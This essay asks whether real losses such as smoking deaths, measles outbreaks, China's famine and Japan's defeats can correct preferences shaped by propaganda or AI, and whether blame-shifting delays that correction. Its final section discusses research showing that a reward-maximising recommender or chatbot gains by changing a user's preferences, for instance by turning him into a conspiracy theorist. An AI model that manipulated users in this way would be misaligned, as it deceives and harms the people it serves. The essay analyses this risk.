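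Even when nobody deliberately falsifies a count of deaths, it can be wrong because of whom the investigators ask. After the Bengal famine of 1943, one investigator asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives had died, and concluded that the famine had killed more men than women. More complete data showed about the usual ratio between the sexes. Sen suggests that the error arose because women were over-represented at the kitchens, and a woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, if only because she has a husband.

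Even when deaths are counted accurately, a rising death rate prompts a society to correct course only if enough people think the deaths are avoidable and the people dying matter, and both judgements can change.

### How far the wish to survive can bend

People who put up with a dangerous or unhealthy life may still want a better one, as the philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last, or who stays with a bad husband, may want food and safety as much as anyone does. She may also want her children fed and a roof over her head, and she may have correctly worked out that she can't have everything. She is making a reasonable trade-off under bad conditions, and an outsider who thinks her wants are defective will misunderstand her and probably design the wrong remedy. Khader applies the term "inappropriately adaptive" only to preferences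 that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones.

The objection partly supports the counterargument. If people are complying but their wants haven't changed, a reformer has much less to undo, and people's behaviour should change as soon as the terms improve. But the objection also weakens the counterargument, because sensible people who are each making the best of their own situation may not protest at all. AI could bring this about just by making people worse off for objecting, without altering their deepest wants.

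The wish to survive is probably one of the hardest to remove. More than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement, died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, most of them from poison, and some seem to have taken it willingly. But about a third of the dead were children, armed guards surrounded the settlement, and nobody knows how many of the adults had a real choice. A movement that persuades its members to die loses them, which limits how far the idea can spread. Sahoo borrows this guardrail from the study of cultural evolution, and it looks strong where a practice kills people quickly.

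The desire to live protects people much less against practices that kill slowly or kill only a few of them. Smokers and drivers do not usually want to die, yet most Americans keep driving although tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. People accept small risks of death in exchange for speed, pleasure, money and honour, and preference shaping could make them value those rewards more. A population that learned to value some AI-supplied pleasure a little more each year could accept a slowly rising death rate even though every member still preferred, other things equal, to live. So it seems quite likely that a society could learn to tolerate losing several years of life expectancy, though unlikely that anyone could teach a whole society to be indifferent to its own destruction.

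### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the culprit

Even if people notice a loss and mind it, they still have to decide who is responsible. The evidence on how they decide is less reassuring than it first appears.

Supporters of a governing party usually view the economy more favorably than its opponents do. Martin Bisgaard's *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015) used survey data to study how these views changed in Britain around the financial crisis of 2008, when the Labour Party was in power. As the economy collapsed, Labour supporters came to agree with everyone else that it was doing badly, but they became less willing to hold the government responsible.

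This result is a problem for anyone who relies on bad outcomes to correct a society. The first four of the six steps worked, but the bias shifted to the fifth, the choice of whom to blame. Better statistics would not have helped, because the partisans were no longer disputing them.

But Labour lost the 2010 election, with 29 per cent of the vote against 35 per cent in 2005. The loss shows that a government can be voted out while its most loyal supporters still excuse it, though the result had many causes and doesn't show that voters correctly identified what caused the crisis. A democracy can remove a government if enough uncommitted voters turn against it, so shifting the blame protects a government only if it convinces many people beyond its loyal supporters.

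Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied daily news reports from Russia's largest state-owned television network for *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (2019). They reasoned that economic news is hard to censor because viewers can check it against their wages and the prices in shops. Consistent with this, they found that the network reported bad economic news rather than suppressing it, but blamed outside causes, such as events in foreign economies, while crediting good news to Russian politicians. The pattern was stronger around elections and protests.

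This evidence shows what the network broadcast, but not how many viewers believed it. Still, people whose job was to protect the leadership, and who had a great deal of control over the news, apparently thought it wiser to admit that things were bad. That supports the counterargument that people cannot easily be talked out of a loss they experience themselves. It also shows that a manipulator who has learned this will try to shift the blame for the loss.

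### Sharks, droughts and influenza

Voters may also blame the government for things it did not cause. The best-known example comes from Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels' paper *Blind Retrospection* and their later book *Democracy for Realists* (2016). In July 1916 sharks killed four people off the coast of New Jersey, and frightened holidaymakers abandoned the resorts. Achen and Bartels estimated that this lowered President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also found that incumbents lost votes because of droughts and floods, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

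In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county returns for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. Achen and Bartels's estimate for New Jersey shrank when Fowler and Hall calculated it in other reasonable ways. They also ran the same analysis on elections without any shark attacks, and it produced apparent effects of a similar size often enough that the original result could easily have been chance. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a reply. Neither side can prove much from one summer and a handful of counties, but the larger dataset seems to me the better guide, and on that evidence voters probably do not punish presidents for shark attacks.

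Achen and Bartels found no sign that American voters punished those in power for the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed more than half a million Americans. They argued that people punish a government for a disaster only if somebody offers them a believable story, true or not, that connects the two. If they are right, the number of deaths matters less than whether anybody can explain them as somebody's fault. A very large loss of life may have no political effect if people see it as a natural event.

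Blind punishment could still help correct some harms. If voters removed the government whenever life got worse and kept it whenever life got better, they might eventually end up with a decent one without understanding policy. But this works only if the cause of the harm leaves office with the incumbent. If the harm comes from AI systems that every party relies on and every large firm uses, it could continue even if voters replaced the government at every election. The vague populist movements Christiano describes, which want reform but have no clear target, would be in roughly this position.

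### What living standards tell the public

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman offer the most explicit account of how a ruler manages blame and when he fails. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015) argues that many recent autocrats stay in power mainly by persuading the public that they are competent, whereas old-fashioned dictators relied more on terror or an official ideology. Guriev and Treisman have since called the newer kind of rule informational autocracy.

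In their model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and the public cannot tell which. People observe their own living standards, which tend to be better under a competent ruler but also depend on luck. They also hear state propaganda, and they may hear through independent media from an informed elite, the minority who know whether the ruler is competent. If the public concludes that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence, and police to put down an uprising. But he has to raise that money through taxes, which lower the living standards by which people judge him.

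Guriev and Treisman show that an incompetent ruler can survive in this model as long as economic shocks are not too large. His reputation may even improve over time, because people take several ordinary years as evidence of competence. He turns to repression only when other methods are no longer enough. He loses power in a deep slump because such a slump is much more likely under a bad ruler than under a good one, and no amount of propaganda he can afford outweighs that evidence.

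A simplified calculation shows what blame-shifting adds. It is not Guriev and Treisman's, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that people begin 70 per cent confident that their ruler is competent and revolt once their confidence falls below 30 per cent. They believe that an incompetent ruler has a bad year half the time and a competent one only a fifth of the time. By Bayes' rule, each bad year multiplies the odds that he is competent by

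0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

The odds start at 7 to 3, or about 2.33. They drop to 0.93 after one bad year and to 0.37 after two. Odds of 0.37 equal a confidence of 27 per cent, so the ruler falls after two bad years in a row.

Suppose television persuades people that foreign sanctions and world markets often cause bad years even under an excellent ruler. They still recognize every bad year, but they can infer less from it about how good their ruler is.

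| How often people think a competent ruler has a bad year | What each bad year does to the odds | Consecutive bad years before a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 0.4 | 2 |
| 30% | × 0.6 | 4 |
| 40% | × 0.8 | 8 |
| 45% | × 0.9 | 17 |
| 50% | no change | Never |

In most rows of the table, the false explanation only delays correction, though the delay can last seventeen terrible years in a row. In the last row, people think bad years are equally common under any ruler, so they can't learn anything about their ruler from a run of bad years, however long. Correction can then disappear altogether without any change in what people want, even if they are fully aware of their losses and hate every one of them.

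The calculation assumes that people are consistent. If outside forces cause the bad years, they should also get some of the credit for the good ones, but the Russian network did not present things that way. Suppose an incompetent ruler's good and bad years alternate. Someone who judges him without television's influence multiplies the odds of his competence by 0.4 after a bad year and by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 after a good one, so each pair of years multiplies them by 0.64 and his reputation soon suffers. Someone who accepts the excuse (the 40% row) and applies it consistently uses 0.8 and 1.2, so the odds still fall, by about 4 per cent per pair. But a viewer who accepts the excuse for the bad years and gives him full credit for the good ones uses 0.8 and 1.6. For her, the odds rise by 28 per cent every two years, even though the ruler is doing no better than before. She is giving a competent ruler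 a 40 per cent chance of a bad year and an 80 per cent chance of a good one, which is inconsistent, but people can hold inconsistent beliefs for quite a while.

Correction is easier in the model than it might be with AI, partly because the public knows whom to judge. A single incompetent ruler is visibly in charge, and removing him removes the problem. If millions of automated systems each contribute a little to a decline in health or savings, there is no single culprit to remove, and each firm that runs them can blame the others with some justification.

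Propaganda is also limited by its cost, which the ruler has to cover with money taken from the people he is trying to impress. A deep slump is therefore especially hard to explain away, because he has the least money for propaganda when he most needs it. If AI makes persuasion very cheap, cost would limit him less. He would still have to account for the hardship people see at home, but he could afford to give each person a different explanation for it.

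## Have measured losses overturned what people had been taught to want?

In Guriev and Treisman's model, a deep enough economic slump brings down a ruler whom propaganda had protected. Real losses have overturned some habits and convictions but not others. The histories of cigarettes, vaccination in the United States, collective farming in China and Japan's exclusion of foreigners give some idea of why, and of how long people can go on suffering losses before they change course.

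### Cigarettes

The average American adult smoked about 50 cigarettes in 1900 and more than 4,000 in 1963. Rolling machines made cigarettes cheap, armies handed them out in both world wars, and advertisers made them look glamorous and, in some campaigns, even healthy. Nicotine kept people smoking, because regular smokers soon feel unwell without it. All this shaped preferences on a very large scale, and much of it was deliberate.

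*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported that deaths from lung cancer recorded on death certificates in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The cause was not clear from these figures. The rise might only have reflected better diagnosis, and Richard Doll first suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (2000), he recalled that he and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill had designed their research to explain the increase.

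Doll and Hill had interviewers ask patients in London hospitals about their smoking. According to *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the interviewers spoke to 2,475 patients, of whom 489 had confirmed lung cancer and another 220 probably had it. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. Doll and Hill then matched each patient who had lung cancer with a patient of the same sex and age group who did not. Among the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers and 2 were not, or odds of about 324 to 1. Among the 649 men they were matched with, 622 were smokers and 27 were not, or about 23 to 1. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer.

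A habit's effects can also be hard to see when almost everyone has the habit. About 96 per cent of the men without lung cancer smoked, so a doctor looking around a ward would have seen smokers in nearly every bed, whatever was wrong with them. The comparison between smokers and non-smokers relied on only 29 non-smokers, though Doll and Hill also had evidence from comparing heavy smokers with light ones. If every man in London had smoked the same amount, their method could not have detected any effect of smoking. Holdouts are therefore useful even if they never complain, because without them there is nobody to compare the majority with.

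Like the Russian broadcasters, the cigarette companies accepted the loss and disputed the blame; they did not try to make people care less about lung cancer. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers, denying that anyone had proved the link between smoking and the disease and promising to pay for research. For decades afterwards they funded scientists and publicists who kept the question looking open. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The strategy worked for about ten years. Sales dipped in 1953 and 1954 but then recovered, and consumption per adult did not peak until 1963.

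In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked then. The proportion fell below 10 per cent for the first time in 2024 and reached 9 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary survey results in Fortune (2026), an average fall of about 2.5 per cent a year for sixty years. Fortune attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and a change in how acceptable it is to smoke in public. Evidence of harm seems to have worked largely by persuading governments to make smoking expensive and inconvenient. As older smokers died, people who had never started took their place.

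Many people died because of the delay. In 2014 the Surgeon General's office estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Smoking and second-hand smoke still kill over 480,000 a year, according to a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figure cited in KTVU's *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (2026).

One might object that tobacco is too easy a test, because many smokers wanted to quit. In a 2015 CDC survey, 68 per cent of adult smokers wanted to stop, 55 per cent had tried in the past year and only about 7 per cent had recently succeeded. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, and a smoker who throws away a packet and then buys another has the first without the second. On this view, the companies had shaped a craving but had never won over smokers' judgement, so the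 evidence only had to strengthen an existing wish to quit.

The objection is partly right, but the survey dates from fifty years after the Surgeon General's report. Some of those smokers presumably wanted to quit because of the warnings, so their wish may be a result of the correction rather than something that made it easy. It is much harder to know how many wanted to quit in 1945, when doctors appeared in cigarette advertisements. Smokers had certainly kept the wish to stay alive, and the evidence worked by showing that smoking conflicted with it.

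The craving for nicotine has declined less than smoking has. ASHE's *CDC: Adult smoking hits 60-year low* reports that between 2017 and 2023 the number of Americans who used only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million. E-cigarettes are probably much less harmful, so this is still an improvement, but many people switched to another way of satisfying the same craving. The American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%* reports that about 18.8 per cent of adults still used some tobacco product in 2024.

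### Covid deaths by party

Hardly any parent who refuses a vaccine wants a sick child, so vaccination tests whether measured losses can change what people have been taught to believe more than what they have been taught to want. It also tests whether losses can overcome party loyalty, because American attitudes to the Covid vaccines came to follow party lines during the pandemic.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, asked whether this affected who died. They linked 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 and over in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter files from 2017. They identified each person's party by registration in Florida and, in Ohio, by the party primary the person had recently voted in. Because the files predate the pandemic, people's reactions to it could not change which party they were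 counted under. From the deaths of 2018 and 2019, they estimated how many people in each county, party and age group would normally have died each week, and they counted deaths above that number as excess deaths.

Until the end of March 2021, deaths were about 19 per cent above normal among both Republicans and Democrats. From April to December, when every adult could get a vaccine, they were 25.8 per cent above normal among Republicans and 18.1 per cent among Democrats. After adjustment for age and state, the gap rose from −0.9 percentage points (indistinguishable from zero) to 7.7 points. It was widest in counties where few people had been vaccinated and close to zero where most had.

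The timing of the gap is the best evidence that vaccination mattered. If Republicans had died more often simply because they were in worse health, the gap should have appeared in the first year too. But Wallace and colleagues had no record of who was vaccinated, and they point out that a risk factor such as poor health or a lack of insurance might have mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. The gap also came mainly from Ohio, and the differences in Florida were small and mostly insignificant. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Even so, different views about the vaccine probably led to deaths.

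The size of the gap helps explain why it might not change many minds. In a town where 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats would normally have died over those nine months, about 126 Republicans and 118 Democrats did. Nobody could notice that difference by going to funerals. People would have to learn of it from researchers, and many of those whose views had put them at risk did not trust researchers.

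The study ends in 2021, so it doesn't show whether the survivors reconsidered. School records suggest that Americans as a whole became less willing to vaccinate. The share of kindergarten pupils who had had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Exemptions from school vaccine rules reached 4.2 per cent, up from 3.6 per cent a year earlier. This was the fourth record in a row, according to Education Week (2026). Religious and personal exemptions account for all of the rise since 2019.

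### Measles comes back

A measles outbreak is much easier to see than a statistical excess because it fills a local hospital with children, most of them unvaccinated. The harm also grows as fewer people vaccinate. According to *Measles Elimination Status* (2025), by the health policy research group KFF, one case infects 12 to 18 other people on average where nobody is immune. If the number is 15, an outbreak dies out only when at least 14 in every 15 people (about 93 per cent) are immune, because each case then infects one person or fewer on average. Health agencies aim for 95 per cent vaccination coverage because the vaccine does not work for everyone.

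American coverage fell below that level, and measles returned. CBS News' *9th measles death recorded in Pennsylvania as outbreak surpasses 1,600 cases* gives 2,289 cases for 2025, a thirty-year high. By 24 November 2026 there had been another 6,039, according to CNA's *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). Three people died in 2025. For 2026 the CDC reported nine deaths while state figures totaled at least 14, because the agency had changed its data source. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000.

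More people did get vaccinated close to the outbreaks. South Carolina had nearly 1,000 cases between October 2025 and April 2026. CNN's *A record-breaking measles outbreak in the US has ended* reports that health workers there gave 31 per cent more MMR doses during the outbreak than a year earlier, and almost twice as many in Spartanburg County, the centre of the outbreak. In New Mexico, which had 99 cases in 2025, uptake rose by 55 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). The Canadian province of Alberta also had an outbreak, and its vaccinations were 50 per cent above the previous year's, according to the province's statement in *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025).

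But a count of doses doesn't show whose minds changed. Many of those doses probably went to children whose parents had already meant to vaccinate them, or to adults who had never had a second dose. Parents who file an exemption have put their refusal in writing, so a fall in exemptions would be much better evidence that deaths can change the minds of convinced opponents.

In Texas, exemptions from the measles vaccine rose after an outbreak that began in Gaines County in January 2025, caused 762 confirmed cases and killed two children. *Notes from the Field*, an official account of the first weeks, describes a close-knit community that distrusted outside institutions and preferred to solve problems itself, and adds that many cases probably went unreported. KSAT's *Measles vaccination rate for Texas kindergarteners increased slightly after 2025 outbreak* (2026) reports that kindergarten coverage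 in Gaines County rose by more than two points the next school year, but only to 80 per cent. Coverage rose by a similar amount in Terry County, to almost 96 per cent, and hardly changed in El Paso and Lubbock, the other two counties with more than 50 cases. Across the state, it rose from 93.2 to 93.3 per cent, while exemptions rose by more than half a percentage point, the largest increase in over a decade.

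Part of that rise may reflect convenience. Texas used to mail exemption forms to parents on request, and a new law let them download the form instead. But legislators passed that law in 2025, the year of the outbreak, making refusal easier while children were in hospital with the disease.

An earlier outbreak in central Ohio, with 90 cases in 2022, seems to have had even less effect. *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* (Martoma, Martoma and Majumder, 2025) used the medical records of a large network of children's clinics. The share of children who had received their first MMR dose on time was 53.6 per cent when the outbreak began and the same 20 months later. The share with a timely second dose rose from 57.9 to 60.2 per cent.

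The first of those measures could hardly have changed, though. A dose counted as timely only if the child was between 12 and 16 months old, and the figure covers everyone from 16 months to 15 years. Most of those children were already past 16 months when the outbreak started, so their parents could no longer change their status. If the ages were spread evenly, about one child in eight reached 16 months during the follow-up, and a rise of 5 percentage points among them would have raised the total by about 0.6 points. The study is therefore consistent with a rise of two or three points among new babies, but probably not with a much larger one.

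The national coverage figure has a similar lag. Children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 were mostly due their first dose in late 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted ordinary care. Coverage may be higher among younger children. CNN reports that in a CDC survey, about 97 per cent of three-year-olds had had at least one dose in 2025, up from 93 per cent in 2024. The 2025 figure is preliminary, the sample is small, and some experts doubt the increase because other routine vaccines did not show it. Exemption figures lag less, since parents usually file exemptions around the time a child starts school.

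The federal response has been mixed. HealthDay's *Top CDC Official Says Measles Surge Is the 'Cost of Doing Business'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the CDC's principal deputy director, Ralph Abraham, called the likely loss of elimination status "the cost of doing business" with porous borders and said that communities that choose not to vaccinate are exercising a personal freedom. KFF lists cuts to public health funding and staff among the reasons the virus kept spreading. But the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has cast doubt on vaccines for years, said after the US lost the status that he recommends the MMR vaccine. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that the CDC committed to regaining the status and said it had put about $100 million into state and local health departments.

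Deaths and illness do seem to persuade people to vaccinate if they live nearby and have no settled objection to vaccines. There is little sign so far that they have persuaded the people whose refusal made the outbreaks possible. Seventeen deaths in two years is very few in a country of more than 300 million, but even a few thousand might not persuade them. Covid killed about 1.1 million Americans, and refusal of routine childhood vaccines rose afterwards. Whether people already accept that vaccines prevent deaths may matter more than how many deaths there are.

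Even a successful correction may not last. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist, told CNN that Americans had largely forgotten measles in the 25 years since its elimination, and that fear was now bringing parents back to vaccination. If he is right, vaccination eliminates the disease, people forget it, more parents refuse the vaccine, and the disease returns. Refusal would not become permanent, but some children would die each time the cycle repeated.

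### China's famine and its reforms

In 1958 China's Communist Party launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years, and merged the country's farms into communes of several thousand households. Newspapers celebrated miraculous harvests, and a local official who reported an ordinary one risked looking disloyal. The party announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes that year, when the true figure was about 200 million.

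Many villagers were enthusiastic at first, when the communal kitchens served as much as anyone could eat, but many others joined because they had no choice. The officials' conviction, above all Mao Zedong's, was what mattered.

False reports turned a poor policy into mass starvation because the state took its share from the reported harvest. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes, reports 200 and owes the state 30 per cent. It hands over 60 tonnes instead of 30 and has 40 left to live on instead of 70. In 1959 the state collected nearly 40 per cent of a harvest that had shrunk to about 170 million tonnes, and it continued to export grain. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that regions which grew more food per person suffered more deaths, not fewer. They explain this by quotas that officials had set in advance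 and could not adjust to the real harvest. (How officials falsify other statistics is a separate matter.)

Estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng put it at 36 million in *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter put it at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). Researchers subtract the deaths they would normally expect from the deaths that occurred, and both of those numbers are uncertain. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about two million. The number of deaths that occurred is uncertain because many families never registered them.

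Some leaders knew about the hunger early on. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the exaggerated reports and the waste. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. News of the losses made the policy more extreme for more than a year, and the worst year of the famine came after Peng's dismissal.

China began its retreat from the Great Leap Forward in late 1960. The party gave villagers back their private plots, closed the communal kitchens, imported several million tonnes of grain in 1961 and moved decisions about farming down to teams of a few dozen households. Death rates were back to normal by 1962. The villagers had wanted to eat all along but lacked the power to act, so nobody had to change their preferences. Amartya Sen has argued that no democracy with a reasonably free press has had a major famine, since journalists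 would report the hunger and voters would punish the government. China's leaders partly believed the inflated harvest figures because nobody was free to contradict them.

The retreat was also incomplete. Some provinces had let households farm their own land, but Mao ended this in 1962. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, who had blamed the disaster mainly on human error, fell from power in the Cultural Revolution and died in custody in 1969. China kept collective farming for another twenty years. There was no second famine, but farmers' living standards rose very little.

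When China began its reforms in 1978, absolute measures gave only limited support for them. Life expectancy had risen from the low forties in 1950 to the mid-sixties. But China looked much worse next to its neighbours. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that income per person in South Korea and Taiwan was about twice China's in 1950, and that by 1978 it was about four times China's in South Korea and more than five times in Taiwan. Chinese delegations toured Western Europe and Japan that year, and Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming the country's leader, visited Japan and Singapore. People were also leaving China for Hong Kong in large numbers, which made the comparison embarrassing.

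China's neighbours had been pulling ahead for years before 1978, so relative poverty alone does not explain the reforms. Mao died in 1976, and leaders he had purged returned to office. Comparison with Japan or Taiwan gave them a strong argument that nobody could safely make while he was alive. The famine probably mattered too. In *Calamity and Reform in China* (1996), the political scientist Dali Yang argues that the provinces that suffered most from it were the quickest to return farming to households once Beijing allowed some latitude. If he is right, people can remember a loss for two decades without any chance to act on it, and the memory can still shape what they do when they get the chance.

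### Perry's ships

The shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had forbidden most Japanese to go abroad since the 1630s and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. By the nineteenth century many samurai regarded the exclusion of foreigners as ancestral law and a matter of honour. The policy was causing hardly any deaths in Japan, which had been at peace for two centuries, and its people had no obvious reason to think they were losing anything.

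In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open relations. He returned the following February with a larger squadron, and in March 1854 the shogun's government agreed to admit American ships to two ports. A further treaty in 1858 opened the country to trade on terms that favoured foreigners.

Japan's government had been warned. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, the government responded only by avoiding provocation, cancelling its standing order to fire on foreign ships. In 1844 the Dutch king sent a letter advising it to open the country, and it rejected the advice the following year. When it asked the regional lords in 1853 how to answer Perry, few favoured trade.

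In 1860s Japan, defeat changed more minds about expelling foreigners than argument did. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū were among the fiercest supporters of expulsion. In 1863 a British squadron bombarded Satsuma's capital after Satsuma men had killed an English merchant. In 1864 ships from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns, which had fired on passing vessels. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not win such a war with their existing weapons, and began buying Western arms. Together they overthrew the shogun in 1868 under a slogan that still called for driving out the barbarians, but once in government they kept the treaties with Western countries and hired foreign engineers.

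These men had given up exclusion but still wanted what lay behind it, a Japan that foreigners could not push around. That explains how they could reverse themselves within about five years, while the smokers took sixty. Their case also shows that a rival's strength tests a society whatever its members prefer, since admiring seclusion did not protect a samurai from shells.

But the test rewards power, which is not the same as a good life. The new government introduced conscription and a money tax on land, and peasants rioted against both. The civil war of 1868 and 1869 killed roughly 8,000 people, and a samurai rebellion in 1877 killed more. Japan went on to defeat China and Russia and to annex Korea. The same test might well push societies shaped by AI the wrong way, since in Christiano's story the states that try to slow down fall behind. A security test could also disappear if AI shaped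 every major country in much the same way, because no country that had developed differently would be left to apply it, as the United States did when it sent Perry to Japan.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | What people had learned to want or believe | What got worse | How long correction took | What the delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes in the US | A craving for nicotine, and the belief that the link to cancer was unproven | Lung cancer deaths | 14 years from Doll and Hill to the Surgeon General's report, then 60 more to reach 9% of adults | More than 20 million early deaths since 1964 |
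| Vaccination in the US | Distrust of vaccines, partly along party lines | Covid deaths, then measles | Unfinished: doses rose near outbreaks, but exemptions are at a record | Excess Covid deaths, and at least 17 deaths from measles in 2025 and 2026 |
| Collective farming in China | Officials' faith in the communes and in their reported harvests | Hunger, later poverty relative to neighbours | About 2 years to a partial retreat, about 20 to reform | 15 to 45 million deaths, and two decades of poverty |
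| Exclusion of foreigners in Japan | Seclusion as law and honour | Military weakness | About 15 years to a new government | Civil war, rebellion and unequal treaties |

Nobody in these cases had learned to want the loss itself. Smokers did not want cancer, refusers did not want measles, Mao presumably did not want a famine, and the samurai did not want to be weak. Each had learned to want or believe something that turned out to conflict with something else they cared about. Where the losses changed what people wanted or believed, they did so by exposing that conflict. This supports the counterargument across a large class of shaped preferences, perhaps most of them. It is much weaker evidence about a society that has stopped caring about what it is losing, as Sahoo imagines.

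Someone also had to be able to see the conflict and act on it. In Japan, the men who lost the battles commanded the domains, so they could respond at once. In China, the people who starved had no say in decisions made by people who had enough to eat. American parents are in between. They can get their own child vaccinated in an afternoon, but an infant too young for the vaccine depends on what the neighbours decide.

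The longer a correction takes, the more likely it is that irreversible change will happen first. With the earlier illustrative risk of 2 per cent a year, a correction that takes 60 years on average comes first about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for one that takes 15 years. One episode is poor evidence for an average, so these figures only indicate how much the difference between the tobacco and Japanese timescales could matter.

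### The losses nobody noticed

Three of the four cases are famous partly because people changed course. When people give something up, they explain why, and historians learn of the loss from their explanation. If a society never gives up a harmful practice, historians may regard it as normal life, just as its members did.

Suppose societies have had 100 harmful wants of this kind and corrected 40 of them. Historians recognise 36 of the corrected wants as harmful, but only 12 of the 60 uncorrected ones. A study of every known case would find a correction rate of 75 per cent (36 out of 48), when the true rate was 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, but this kind of bias is hard to avoid because nobody can list the cases that nobody has recognised.

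Leaded petrol is a near miss that suggests what an undetected harm might look like. Oil companies began selling it in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Lead lowers a child's IQ by a few points, too little for a parent to see, and where every child breathes the same air, parents have no unexposed child nearby for comparison. Researchers needed blood tests and large surveys to find the damage. A slightly smaller or more evenly spread harm might have gone undetected.

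The security test is also subject to survivorship bias, because a list of countries that reformed in time leaves out those that lost the power to reform. Korea's rulers, too, kept most foreigners out in the nineteenth century, and by 1910 Korea was a Japanese colony.

The bias can also run the other way, because historians are drawn to disasters and quick corrections usually leave no record. Few people would know about Dantzig's vinegar if he had not written it down, and people must have dropped thousands of bad ideas within a week. A fairer test would use cases chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. American vaccination comes closest because it is still unresolved, and it is also the case in which losses seem to have changed the fewest minds among people who were already convinced.

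## Can AI shape preferences widely and lastingly, and has harm forced a correction?

Cigarette companies had to wait for sales figures to learn whether their advertisements made people smoke more. A recommendation algorithm receives feedback within seconds of showing someone a video, and a chatbot receives it whenever a user replies, leaves or presses a thumbs-up button. A system that learns from these reactions may change what people want even if its builders didn't intend it to.

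### Why changing the user can pay

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains the incentive with an imaginary user, Bob. In his natural state, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores each showing at −100. If an AI system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further showings at +100. He returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops.

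Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the system maximises the total of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time. The table gives what the system scores by showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Steps | Total, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Total, scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |
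| 30 | 2,800 | −3,000 |

From three steps onwards, the system does better by changing Bob than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that the same is true of recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score), because their score is the total number of clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

One remedy is to make the system look only one step ahead, so that it counts only the immediate loss of 100. But Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Another remedy is to score every outcome by the original Bob's preferences. That protects him if he starts out in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will act to keep him one. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences on the first day might likewise keep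 encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which version of a person should count, and every rule either permitted some bad influence or was so cautious that the AI could often do nothing.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is bad. If the table were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a good teacher whose student hated the lessons at first and later loved them.

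Bob's case mixes wants with beliefs, because a conspiracy theorist has mostly changed his mind about the facts. Carroll and colleagues combine the two deliberately, using "cognitive state" to cover anything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, including beliefs and emotions. A system with this incentive would be rewarded equally for creating a new want or a new false belief, so it would presumably end up producing whichever was easier.

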